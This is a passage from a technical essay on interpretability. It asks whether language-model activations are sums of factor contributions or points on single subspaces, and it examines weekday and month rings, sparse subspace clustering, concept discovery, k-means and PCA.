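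Finally, suppose there is no interaction, but the corpus contains Monday only in the shop sentence, Wednesday only in the birth sentence and Friday only in the ferry sentence. The centred word averages are then (2,−2,3), (2,2,−3) and (−4,0,0). Monday and Wednesday have the same first coordinate, and most of their difference comes from the sentences. Repeating each sentence a thousand times would not correct these averages.

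### How well centring works on natural text

Gupta and colleagues tested the subtraction on web text. They took 32,799 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a day of the week, and made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day. They recorded the final token's activation at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B and projected it onto the plane in which the days form a ring. They had found that plane using a separate set of excerpts.

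Before centring, activations for the same weekday were scattered around their mean by 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring weekdays were only 0.90 radii apart. Subtracting each excerpt's mean reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, and seven separate clusters appeared. About seven eighths of the original variance around the weekday means came from a shift common to all seven days, as the additive term a_s predicts.

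The remaining eighth is interaction. Part of it seems harmless, because some contexts enlarged or shrank the whole ring without turning it. If context s multiplies every day part by λ_s, the interaction is (λ_s − 1)b_w, which lies in the same subspace as b_w, so the factor subspace stays the same. However, the measurement covers only the weekday plane, and the interaction could be larger in other directions. Houghton and colleagues found growing interactions between words and grammatical classes, which is a reason not to assume that the interaction is small.

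### Calendar rings in Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi used the same centring for days and months at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. The activations for each set of words formed a ring, and moving the activation of a day or month token around its ring changed the probabilities the model gave to day or month names. Dalili and Mahdavi do not state how many carrier sentences the ring plots contain.

Separate tests used 16 templates per concept, which gives 192 prompts for months and 112 for weekdays. Each prompt names a month or day and then repeats the sentence up to that name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". The tests used an autoencoder that has small subspaces as its units and was trained on general text. One eight-dimensional unit detected month names best. Removing this subspace from the activation of the month token lowered the probability of a month name as the next word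 from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays, the corresponding removal lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

They also averaged the unit's contribution over the month names in four templates. In the other twelve, they replaced the month with a noun such as "lamp" and added twice the average vector. This raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. A vector estimated in some sentences works in others, as the sum model predicts. But the vector is an average over months, and the score counts any month name as a success, so the test measures what the months have in common and is weak evidence about whether each month keeps its place on the ring from sentence to sentence.

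### Single-template curves in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues fixed one template per concept and recorded the final token's activation at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions.

| Concept | Template | Prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside | 150 | line |
| Age | They are {age} years old. | 99 | line |
| Colour | The hex code {h_code} is for the color | about 900 | paraboloid |
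| Day | It's {time} on {day} | 420 | circle |

In the temperature template, the final token is always "outside", so the curve comes entirely from information the model has carried over from earlier in the sentence. This is another reason why fixing the token does not fix the activation. In the day template, both the day and the time vary.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether these shapes affect the model's output. They kept enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance, divided the range of each concept into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each bin. They then placed evenly spaced points on the straight lines between neighbouring averages, chose a prompt near the middle of the range and shifted its activation by the difference between each point and the overall mean. For temperature, they added the words ", which is" to the prompt and tracked the probabilities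 of "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning". For days, they added "What day is it?" and tracked the seven day names. The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

These tests show that the variation in the plot affects the model's output for that template. Smooth output is weaker evidence that the positions between two days represent anything in the model. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday ring at layer 28, near the output, the response was fairly smooth. At layer 2 it moved in steps, changing little near each weekday and rapidly in between. The ring may therefore be seven separate positions in calendar order, with a curve drawn through them by researchers.

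### What a curve from one template leaves open

If a template has one slot and the slot holds a number, the activation is a function of that number, whichever model is true. The one-subspace model fits these activations with a single label, and the sum model fits them with one varying factor and a constant, so plotting them cannot help to choose between the two models.

A small number of points also limits the dimension. Seven weekday averages always lie in a flat set of at most six dimensions, even if their positions are random. Their order around a circle is more informative. There are 6!/2 = 360 possible orders if direction and starting point don't matter, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed tour through the seven averages followed the calendar in every ring they fitted.

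The 150 activations for temperature could have spread over 149 dimensions. If a few components cover most of their variance, the model represents temperature in an orderly, low-dimensional way within this template. The plot does not show whether the same subspace carries temperature in other sentences, whether other factors use overlapping directions, or how many factors are active in an ordinary token.

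A more informative experiment varies two factors at once, here the weekday and the hour. If their contributions add, the activations for each weekday should form a curve across the hours, and the seven curves should be shifted copies of one another. The activations for the clock-time prompts come close to this. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

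The two factors also had separate effects. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday token's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, and the model's predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moves of the same length along the off-ring difference between "early" and "late" shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

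This corrects an earlier reading by Engels and colleagues, who found that words for early and late times shift a weekday towards its neighbours and took the ring to represent time continuously. The shifts from clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, produced shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Engels and colleagues also obtained their circles differently, by keeping only the contribution of one group of related SAE atoms and only the tokens on which that group was active.

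### Parallel copies

Suppose a researcher groups activations by token and examines how each group varies. If token w contributes a constant c_w and some other factor h varies, the group lies in

c_w + V_h

Changing the token changes the shift but not V_h. The groups are therefore parallel copies of one subspace, as with the hour curves for Monday and Tuesday. Interactions can tilt or distort the copies, so in practice they may be only roughly parallel.

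Many subspace clustering methods use the one-subspace model without centres, where every subspace passes through the origin. To fit a shifted copy of V_h, a subspace needs an extra dimension to contain c_w. The enlarged subspaces of two tokens then share all of V_h, so they are hard to tell apart.

The simplest case is two horizontal lines in the plane, one made up of the points (t,1) and the other of the points (t,2). The only subspace through the origin that contains either line is the whole plane. The points (1,1) and (2,2) are on different horizontal lines but on the same line through the origin, so a method that looks for lines through the origin would group them together.

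Subtracting the overall mean does not solve this, because the two lines are still at different heights. Subtracting each group's own mean puts both lines on the horizontal axis, which recovers the direction of the common factor but discards the difference between the groups. An MFA avoids the problem by giving each region its own centre, although it still has to learn V_h again for every token.

The parallel copies also help test the two models. If the sum model holds and the same factors vary in each group, the activations should vary in mostly the same directions across tokens. The one-subspace model does not predict this, because its subspaces can have any orientation.

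### A circle from co-occurrence alone

Even a clean ring of months need not be one two-dimensional factor. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built a case in which the factors are known. They divided a corpus of encyclopedia text into about 1.6 million training samples, each made of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. For each sample they recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in it, as a list f of zeros and ones that keeps no information about word order. An autoencoder compressed f to m numbers and reconstructed it:

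f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The compressed vector Wf is the sum of the columns of W for the words present, so this is the sum model with one direction per word.

With m = 1,000, the twelve columns for the months formed a circle in calendar order, although the training task did not involve dates. January appears in passages with December and February more often than with August, and the autoencoder can use this by giving months that often appear together similar directions. PCA on the entries for the twelve months in the raw lists produced the same circle without any training.

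Some algebra explains the shape. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Apart from a constant vector, the correlation matrix then has eigenvectors with entries

cos(2πkj/12) and sin(2πkj/12)

for month j, where k counts the waves per year. If the correlation falls smoothly with distance, the slowest wave, k = 1, has the largest eigenvalue. Plotting its cosine against its sine puts the twelve months on a circle.

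The circle also depended on how much the autoencoder had to compress. As m grew, the month columns approached right angles to one another and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement up to larger values of m. In this setting, the circle reflects both the statistics of the text and a shortage of dimensions.

The points in this plot are the directions of twelve separate factors, and several can be active at once. A passage that mentions both January and July activates both factors, and their contributions roughly cancel in the plane of the circle. A single factor with the month as its value could represent only one of them. Plots that use one month per prompt cannot distinguish twelve factors from one.

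Gupta and colleagues tested prompts that mention two weekdays, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and recorded the activation at the final full stop. Most activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other, although two equally strong contributions would have put them in between. They moved 21–27% closer to the centre when the prompt favoured neither day. At that token, the days behave more like competing values of one factor than like separate factors that add up. The model may have selected one day before the full stop, so this result doesn't show how it represents the days at earlier tokens.

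Co-occurrence does not explain every such shape either. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the map coordinates in the city representations lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates lowered it to 22%.

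## Why does sparse subspace clustering break down on sums?

Sparse subspace clustering assumes the one-subspace model. It sorts points by subspace without knowing the subspaces or their dimensions in advance. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, built it on self-expression, which means writing each data point as a combination of others. If the points are sums, a combination can reproduce a point exactly while mixing points with different support patterns.

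### The algorithm

Let the columns of X be the data points. For each point x_i, the algorithm looks for coefficients c_i that solve

minimise ‖c_i‖₁ subject to x_i = X c_i and c_ii = 0

The norm ‖c_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the condition c_ii = 0 stops a point from representing itself. A subspace usually contains more points than it has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations reproduce x_i. Finding the combination with the fewest points is NP-hard. Elhamifar and Vidal instead minimise ‖c_i‖₁, which is a convex problem and tends to select few points. Ideally, a point in a plane gets two nonzero coefficients, both for other points in that plane.

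The coefficients then become a graph with one node per data point. The link between points i and j has the weight

w_ij = |c_ij| + |c_ji|

so two points are linked if either one uses the other.

Spectral clustering splits this graph into groups. It uses the link weights to form a matrix called the normalised Laplacian. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues separate weakly connected parts of the graph. To find n clusters, the method takes n of these eigenvectors, uses them to give each point n coordinates, and groups the points by distance in those coordinates. Every point belongs to exactly one cluster. A few weak links between groups have little effect, because the split depends mainly on the strong links.

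One variant of the method tolerates noise. Another requires each point's coefficients to add up to one, which allows for subspaces that don't pass through the origin. This variant can separate the two parallel lines from the previous section.

The method works well on data that fit its assumption. Elhamifar and Vidal used it to sort tracked points by motion in 155 videos, each with two or three moving things. Each tracked point belongs to one rigid motion, and its path through the video lies in a subspace of at most four dimensions. Given the number of motions, the method put 2.18% of the points in the wrong group on average, compared with 2.56% to 5.41% for the alternatives they tested. The task was not easy, because the subspaces were less than 10 degrees apart at their closest.

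### When do the links stay inside one subspace?

A representation of x is subspace-preserving if every point with a nonzero coefficient lies in the same subspace as x. If this holds for all points, the graph has no links between points in different subspaces, which makes spectral clustering easy.

Elhamifar and Vidal proved that this always happens when the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together, and the data contain enough points to span each subspace. To see why, suppose a combination for x includes points from other subspaces. Their total contribution lies in the span of those other subspaces. It must also lie in x's own subspace, since x and the rest of the combination do. When the subspaces are independent, these two spaces share only zero, so the combination still equals x without the outside points, and dropping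 them lowers the objective.

Four orthogonal planes in eight dimensions are independent. If each data point has one active factor, sparse subspace clustering is therefore guaranteed to link each point only to others in its own plane.

Without independence, some points of a subspace can also be built entirely from points outside it. The result then depends on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which the method minimizes. Elhamifar and Vidal considered disjoint subspaces, where any two meet only at the origin. They showed that the method gives a subspace-preserving representation of every point in a subspace exactly when building such points from inside always takes a smaller sum than building them from outside.

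Inside solutions become expensive when a subspace has few points or when its points crowd around a few directions. Outside solutions become cheap when other subspaces are close. Soltanolkotabi and Candés (2012), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, measure closeness by the affinity

aff(S,T) = √(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_d)

Here θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in S and a direction in T. θ₂ is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to θ_d, where d is the smaller of the two dimensions. Dividing by √d gives the normalised affinity, which *Robust subspace clustering* (2013) also uses. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other.

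### Four planes, two at a time

If two factors are active in each data point, the same four orthogonal planes give six support patterns: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. Each pattern has a four-dimensional subspace. The dimensions of these subspaces add up to 24, but the whole space has only eight, so the guarantee for independent subspaces no longer applies.

The subspaces of {1,2} and {1,3} share plane 1, and their remaining directions are orthogonal. The four angles between them are 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees, which gives an affinity of √2 and a normalised affinity of √(2/4), or about 0.71. The subspaces of {1,2} and {3,4} are orthogonal and have affinity 0. Each pattern's subspace shares one plane with each of four others and is orthogonal to the fifth.

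The worst case, in which two patterns differ in only one factor, gets worse as more factors are active. If two patterns of k orthogonal factors share s of them, and all factors have the same dimension, their normalised affinity is √(s/k). For patterns that differ in one factor, this is 0.87 with four active factors and 0.97 with twenty.

Take unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃ from planes 1, 2 and 3. The point

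x = (e₁ + e₂)/√2

has the pattern {1,2}. It is also the sum of two points with other patterns:

(e₁ + e₂)/√2 = (e₁ + e₃)/√2 + (e₂ − e₃)/√2

The first point on the right has the pattern {1,3} and the second has the pattern {2,3}. Their contributions from plane 3 cancel. Both coefficients are 1, so their ℓ1 norm is 2, and the representation is exact even though neither point has the same pattern as x.

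The variant in which the coefficients add up to one does not rule this out. If the data also contain the negative of the second point, half of the second point minus half of its negative gives the same result, and the absolute values of the coefficients have the same sum.

To compare this with a solution from inside the pattern, let f₁ and f₂ be the unit vectors perpendicular to e₁ and e₂ in planes 1 and 2. Suppose that the data contain two points of pattern {1,2} in which both contributions are turned by an angle θ, one in each direction:

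p₊ = cos θ · x + sin θ · (f₁ + f₂)/√2

p₋ = cos θ · x − sin θ · (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Their sum is 2 cos θ · x, so x = (p₊ + p₋)/(2 cos θ), at a cost of 1/cos θ.

| Angle θ between x and its two same-pattern neighbours | Cost of using them | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.02 | same pattern |
| 30° | 1.15 | same pattern |
| 60° | 2.00 | equal |
| 75° | 3.86 | other patterns |

The break-even angle of 60 degrees applies beyond this pair. All points have length one, so the absolute values of the coefficients in any combination that reproduces x sum to at least 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and the nearest point used, counting a point and its negative as the same. If all same-pattern points are more than 60 degrees from x, the method chooses the solution from the other two patterns. It also chooses that solution when pattern {1,2} has fewer than four other points in general position,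 because they can't reproduce x.

This happens when a pattern is rare. If patterns {1,3} and {2,3} have thousands of points and {1,2} has only three, the method will link x to points from the two common patterns. These links are partly reasonable, since each of these points shares a factor with x, but they connect x to two groups that are supposed to be separate clusters.

### Few patterns and ample data

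Patterns need not be rare. Suppose that each of the six patterns has 1,000 points, that the two contributions in each point have equal length, and that their directions within the planes are random. About 25 points in x's pattern then have both contributions within 20 degrees of x's, or both within 20 degrees of the negatives of x's. These points very likely surround x, in which case some combination of them equals x with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1/cos 20°, or 1.064.

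This limits how much the other patterns can contribute to the cheapest solution. Points with another pattern share at most one plane with x, so their inner product with x is at most 1/√2. Suppose the cheapest solution costs 1 + δ and the coefficients of the other-pattern points have a total size C. The inner product of x with itself is 1, which gives

1 ≤ (1 + δ − C) + C/√2, and therefore C ≤ 3.41 δ

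With δ = 0.064, points from other patterns carry at most 0.22 of a total of about 1.06. This share shrinks towards zero as the data become denser. Spectral clustering should then be able to recover the six patterns, even if weak links between them remain.

The published guarantees don't settle the matter. Elhamifar and Vidal have a sufficient condition based on the smallest angle between subspaces, which fails automatically when subspaces intersect, because that angle is zero. Soltanolkotabi and Candés proved that the method can succeed with intersecting subspaces, provided that the affinity is low enough. For subspaces of equal dimension d with ρd + 1 random points each, and N points in total, their condition is

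aff/√d < c √(log ρ) / (4√2 · (2 log N + t))

where a larger t gives a higher probability of success. With the value c = 1/√8 that they give for densely sampled subspaces, the right-hand side stays below 0.01 for the six patterns, however many points there are. The overlapping patterns have a normalised affinity of 0.71, so the theorem does not cover them. It is a sufficient condition with conservative constants, however, and the method can work well outside it.

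Elhamifar and Vidal tested sparse subspace clustering on three four-dimensional subspaces in 50 dimensions. Each subspace lay in the sum of the other two, as the subspaces of {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} also do. With enough points and large enough angles between the subspaces, the clustering error fell to zero. At small angles, adding points increased the error because the number of unwanted links also grew. This gives some reason for caution, but the result does not carry over directly, because their subspaces met only at the origin, while pattern subspaces share whole planes but can be orthogonal in the remaining directions.

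The assumption of equal lengths matters too. If the contribution from plane 1 is much longer than the one from plane 2, x lies close to plane 1, which belongs to three patterns. Points of {1,3} and {1,4} with small second contributions are then almost as useful for reproducing x as points of its own pattern, {1,2}.

Even perfect clustering would return only the six pattern subspaces. PCA on the cluster for {1,2} would not show how its four dimensions divide into two planes, so a researcher would still have to intersect the subspaces to recover the factors.

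### Many patterns

The theory of sparse subspace clustering assumes that each subspace contains more points than it has dimensions. In the earlier example with 128 factors, four active at a time, and 300,000 samples, about 97% of the samples have a pattern that no other sample shares. Every representation of these samples therefore has to use samples with other patterns.

If the factor subspaces are orthogonal, a combination that reproduces a sample with the pattern {1,2,3,4} must include at least one other sample in which factor 1 is active, and likewise for factors 2, 3 and 4. The sample is therefore linked to samples that share factor 1, samples that share factor 2, and so on. It may also be linked to samples that share none of its factors but help cancel unwanted contributions.

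These links form chains. A sample with pattern {1,2,3,4} can link to one with {4,5,6,7}, which can link to one with {7,8,9,10}. A path then connects the first and last samples even though they share no factor. The graph no longer splits into separate groups, so we can't find the number of subspaces by counting groups.

Spectral clustering still returns a partition when given the number of clusters, but there is no correct partition for it to find. Grouping a sample that contains factors 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the other samples that contain factor 1 separates it from most of the samples that contain factor 2, 3 or 4. Labeling each sample by its full set of factors is valid in principle, but almost every cluster would then have only one member.

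Bhalla and colleagues draw two conclusions from the sum model. First, self-expression cannot be subspace-preserving, because a point's coefficients must involve all the manifolds active in it. Second, data points have no labels, so the researchers cluster dictionary atoms instead. They say they are not rejecting the earlier literature, which in their view lacks only additivity.

The first consequence holds if the representation is supposed to preserve the factor subspaces, since a point with two active factors generally lies in neither factor's subspace. It can fail for pattern subspaces, because the links can stay almost entirely within the right subspace when patterns are few and well sampled, as in the four-plane example. The second consequence can fail in the same case, because a repeated pattern can serve as a label. Both consequences hold in practice when hundreds of factors combine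 freely.

Fel and colleagues write, more cautiously, that sums break the matrix of link weights or at least change its meaning. A change of meaning fits the example better. The links still carry information about shared factors, but they aren't evidence that two points belong to the same subspace.

More flexible versions of the method do not avoid the problem by themselves. Bhalla and colleagues list extensions that use kernels, neural networks or curved manifolds, and all of them still give each point one label. They can replace a flat subspace with a curved manifold, but the sum of contributions from two manifolds still lies on neither.

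### Concept discovery in image classifiers

Researchers have used sparse subspace clustering on neural network activations, mainly in vision. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) used it to find concepts in image classifiers, defining a concept as a low-dimensional subspace of a layer's activations. Earlier methods had mostly represented a concept by a single direction. Fel and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this line of work was the first to treat concepts as multi-dimensional.

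MCD starts with activations from different locations in a set of images. It clusters them with sparse subspace clustering, then applies PCA to each cluster to get a basis for its subspace. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022), a forerunner of MCD by the same researchers, gives more detail. It takes a random selection of activations, uses a version of self-expression that scales to large samples, and removes outliers before clustering. Each selected activation ends up either in one cluster or among the outliers.

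The outlier step is risky if activations are sums. It discards activations whose coefficients have a total size above the 75th percentile. An activation with a rare combination of common factors can require large coefficients to reproduce from the other activations, so the step may remove it even though each factor is well represented in the data.

Fel and colleagues object that the method assigns each token to a single subspace instead of a sum of several. This is accurate for the discovery step, but MCD does not stop there. Once it has the subspaces C¹ to Cⁿ, it adds their orthogonal complement C^⊥, which contains all directions perpendicular to every concept, and writes each new activation φ as

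φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φⁿ + φ^⊥

Each term lies in one concept subspace, and its length indicates how strongly that concept is present, so several concepts can be present at the same location. SSCCD also allows a new activation to match several concepts or none, because it compares the angle between the activation and each concept subspace with a threshold for that concept.

The sum also helps MCD explain a classifier's decisions, which is its main purpose. In the last hidden layer of the networks studied, the score for a class is the inner product of the averaged activation with a weight vector w, plus a constant. Each inner product φˡ · w is therefore one concept's contribution to the score, and these contributions add up to the score minus the constant. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), a later evaluation, also describes MCD as decomposing an activation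 over all its concept subspaces. In its tests, explanations from earlier unsupervised concept methods, including MCD, gave large errors when used to reproduce a network's outputs.

Unlike the sum model, MCD's additive step has no sparsity, so every concept generally contributes to every activation. It also differs in needing a unique decomposition, which requires the concept subspaces to be independent and so rules out superposition among the discovered concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the subspaces are pairwise disjoint, but this is not enough. Any two of the planes A, B and C from the first section meet only at the origin, yet the point (3,4,1,2) has several decompositions.

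Independence was at least possible in their experiments, because the concepts had far fewer dimensions in total than the layer. For ten ImageNet classes and the network ResNet50v2, they chose enough concepts to cover half of the squared length of the class's weight vector. This took an average of 4.8 concepts with 44.2 dimensions each, or about 212 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. K-means, which clusters by distance, needed 2.7 concepts with 74.7 dimensions each, and PCA needed 146.7 single directions.

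They also removed image regions in order of the relevance of their concepts and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. It fell faster with concepts from sparse subspace clustering than with those from k-means or an earlier method that clusters image segments. For a picture of a golden retriever, sparse subspace clustering separated the head from the fur, while the methods with orthogonal concepts did not. These results suggest that clustering by subspace found more useful units than the alternatives. The experiment does not test whether a cluster contains one factor or several, and each image location counted only towards its strongest concept.

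A comparison of dimensions hints that clusters may combine several factors. Fel and colleagues trained BSFs on another vision model, DINOv3, and found that the learned subspaces used about two to four dimensions on average, even when allowed sixteen. An average MCD concept has 44 dimensions, which could hold many factors of that size. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the networks, layers and ways of estimating dimension all differ.

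Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that if two concept subspaces overlap, one can remove the intersection from both and treat it as a separate concept. If the clusters were support patterns, this would be a step towards recovering the factors. They report that they never needed to do this, but that is only weak evidence against shared factors, because noise makes it unlikely that two estimated subspaces intersect exactly in 2,048 dimensions, even if the true ones do.

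A single label is also defensible in these images, because many locations show one recognisable thing, such as a basketball, a shirt or a gym floor, and the forerunner's concepts for the basketball class matched such parts. If one part dominates the activation, assigning the location to one cluster loses little when the goal is to find parts. But a shirt also has a colour and may be in shadow, and Fel and colleagues found subspaces for lighting and shadow in DINOv3 that apply across objects. A clustering that assigns the location to "shirt" cannot also assign it to "shadow", so the discovery step has difficulty separating a shadow subspace from the objects that shadows fall on.

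## What do clusters of whole activation vectors show in language models?

Clustering by distance does not use self-expression. The standard method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centroids. It assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the clusters barely change. K-means returns clusters whether or not the data form separate groups, so finding clusters is not evidence for the one-subspace model. If activations are sums, the clusters correspond to combinations of factors.

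### Thirty-five clusters from two factors

Suppose each activation is the sum of a weekday part and a topic part, plus a little noise, with seven weekdays and five topics. The activations then form 7 × 5 = 35 tight groups, and k-means finds all of them if it has 35 centroids and a good starting point. Each cluster corresponds to one combination of weekday and topic, such as Mondays in sports reports or Mondays in legal texts, so no single cluster contains all the Mondays.

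The separate parts can still be recovered from the centroids. Averaging the five Monday centroids and subtracting the mean of all 35 gives the Monday part relative to an average day. Eleven vectors determine the whole grid: the overall mean, six weekday deviations and four topic deviations. (The seventh weekday and the fifth topic follow from the rest, because each set of deviations adds up to zero.) Three more factors with ten values each would raise the number of clusters to 35,000, but the number of vectors needed only to 38.

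With fewer than 35 centroids, k-means has to merge groups. It minimises the total squared distance between activations and their centroids, so it keeps the distinctions that account for the most variance. If the topic part has variance 4 and the weekday part has variance 1, grouping by topic into five clusters leaves a variance of 1 within each cluster, while grouping by weekday into seven leaves 4. A researcher who sets seven clusters, hoping to find the days of the week, will instead get topics, with one or two split further.

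### One factor among fifty-one

The same arithmetic applies to distances between individual activations. When the factor subspaces are orthogonal, squared distances add up across factors. Leaving noise aside,

‖x − x′‖² = Σ_g ‖D_g z_g − D_g z′_g‖²

If the factors vary independently and factor g has variance v_g, two random activations have an expected squared distance of 2 Σ v_g. With 51 factors of equal variance v, each contributes about 2% of this. Two activations that share a weekday but are otherwise random have an expected squared distance of 100v instead of 102v, which makes the distance between them about 1% shorter.

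Chance differences in the other factors easily hide such a small effect. If each contribution follows a round two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the squared distance between two random activations has a standard deviation of 14% of its mean. The nearest neighbours of a Monday activation will then be Mondays only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Sparsity helps a little. Suppose two activations each have 20 active factors, all with contributions of length 1. Their squared distance is 40 if they have no factor in common and 38, or 5% less, if they have one identical contribution.

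A factor's variance matters much more. If one of the 51 factors has variance 50v and the rest have variance v, that factor accounts for half of the expected squared distance, and the clusters will mostly group points by it. So a factor that never shows up in the clusters may be absent from the activations, or it may vary less than others.

### Why centroids do not lie on a factor's manifold

Bhalla and colleagues prove a lemma that expresses this problem geometrically. It concerns landmarks, which are points in activation space that stand for the data around them, as centroids do. Let M₁ and M₂ be manifolds that contain the possible contributions of two factors and lie in orthogonal subspaces V₁ and V₂. Let δ be the length of the shortest contribution in M₂, and assume that δ > 0.

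Now suppose a set of landmarks covers the Minkowski sum M₁ + M₂ with precision ε. This means that every point of the sum has a landmark within ε, and every landmark lies within ε of the sum. Then every landmark P satisfies

distance(P, M₁) ≥ δ − ε

To prove this, write P = m₁ + m₂ + r, where m₁ and m₂ are contributions of the two factors and r is an error no longer than ε. Take any point m₁′ of M₁ and project P − m₁′ onto V₂. The projection removes m₁ and m₁′, because both lie in V₁, and leaves m₂ plus the projection of r. The result has length at least δ − ε. Since a projection never makes a vector longer, P − m₁′ is at least that long too.

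For example, let M₁ be a circle of radius 3 and M₂ a circle of radius 4. Their sum is the surface of a torus. With ε = 0.1, every landmark is at least 3.9 away from M₁ and at least 2.9 away from M₂. Adding landmarks makes ε smaller, which only raises these bounds. It also takes roughly n² landmarks to cover the torus as finely as n landmarks cover one circle.

Blending landmarks does not separate the factors either. The midpoint between "Monday, sports" and "Thursday, law" averages both the weekday contributions and the topic contributions. If the weekdays lie on a circle, the average of two weekdays falls inside it, where there is no weekday. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that no choice of landmarks isolates the contribution of one factor.

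The assumption δ > 0 matters because a factor in the sum model is often absent and then contributes nothing. If only two factors existed, an activation with just one of them active would lie on that factor's own manifold, and a landmark could lie there too. With twenty active factors, M₂ stands for the sum of everything else in the activation, which is unlikely to be close to zero. The lemma also applies only to the positions of landmarks, so comparing landmarks can still reveal the factors, as averaging the Monday centroids does.

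### What PCA returns inside a cluster

Running PCA on each cluster, as MCD does for image classifiers, does not necessarily separate the factors that still vary within it. The principal components are always perpendicular, but each one can mix several factors.

Suppose two factors vary independently along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each with variance 1. The first principal component points halfway between them, about 27 degrees from each, and has variance 1.6. The second is perpendicular to the first and has variance 0.4. Moving an activation along either component changes both factors.

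If the two directions are orthogonal but have equal variance, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane fits equally well, so the pair PCA returns depends on noise. PCA separates the factors reliably only if they are orthogonal and differ in variance.

### Which differences dominate in real activations

In real models, a few coordinates can outweigh all the others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of such dimensions in every transformer it examines, with magnitudes ten to a hundred times the median. A coordinate a hundred times larger than a typical one adds ten thousand times as much to a squared length, and it adds that much more to squared distances too if it also varies a hundred times as much.

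A large coordinate that hardly varies has little effect on the ordinary distance between vectors, but it raises their cosine similarity. For example, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in four languages in Google's Gemma models. One very large dimension dominated the lengths of these directions and made them look much more alike, so the researchers set it to zero before measuring similarity.

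The effect varies a lot between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where values reach about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, the largest values grow gradually to only 30 or 40, and it takes hundreds of components to reach the same share of variance. Clustering by plain distance is therefore risky in models with very large activations, because one or two directions can almost entirely determine the clusters.

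The current token also has a strong influence on clusters. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered the activations at 100,000 token positions at every layer of several GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 models. They rescaled each activation to length one, reduced it to 50 dimensions with a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbours together, and searched for dense regions, leaving tokens outside them unassigned. The median share of tokens assigned to any cluster was 45%, with about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones.

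A language model then labelled the clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The input tokens best explained 93.4% of the clusters in Llama and 96.3% in Qwen, including clusters of related words as well as clusters of a single word. The remaining clusters reflected both the input and the next token. In Llama, 45.7% of the clusters were semantic and 45.1% syntactic, compared with 39.8% and 53.2% in Qwen. Clusters that combined meaning and syntax became more common in later layers.

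We would expect these results if each activation vector were a sum in which the current token contributes much of the variance. The unassigned tokens could be those with rare combinations of factors. But the one-subspace model also allows clusters of related tokens, and the share of unassigned tokens depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size of 50.

Token identity does not dominate every vector that a transformer computes. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes clusters of attention keys, the vectors that an attention head uses to decide which tokens are relevant. In about 70% of the clusters for one kind of test prompt and 90% for another, no single token type made up more than half of the cluster. One cluster contained environmental vocabulary from several passages. Keys are projections of activations and may discard much of what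 identifies a token. There were also only 256 clusters, so a prompt with many more distinct tokens would produce mixed clusters anyway.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

The strongest case for the one-subspace view comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, who applied mixtures of factor analyzers to language models. Component k of the mixture generates an activation as

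x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

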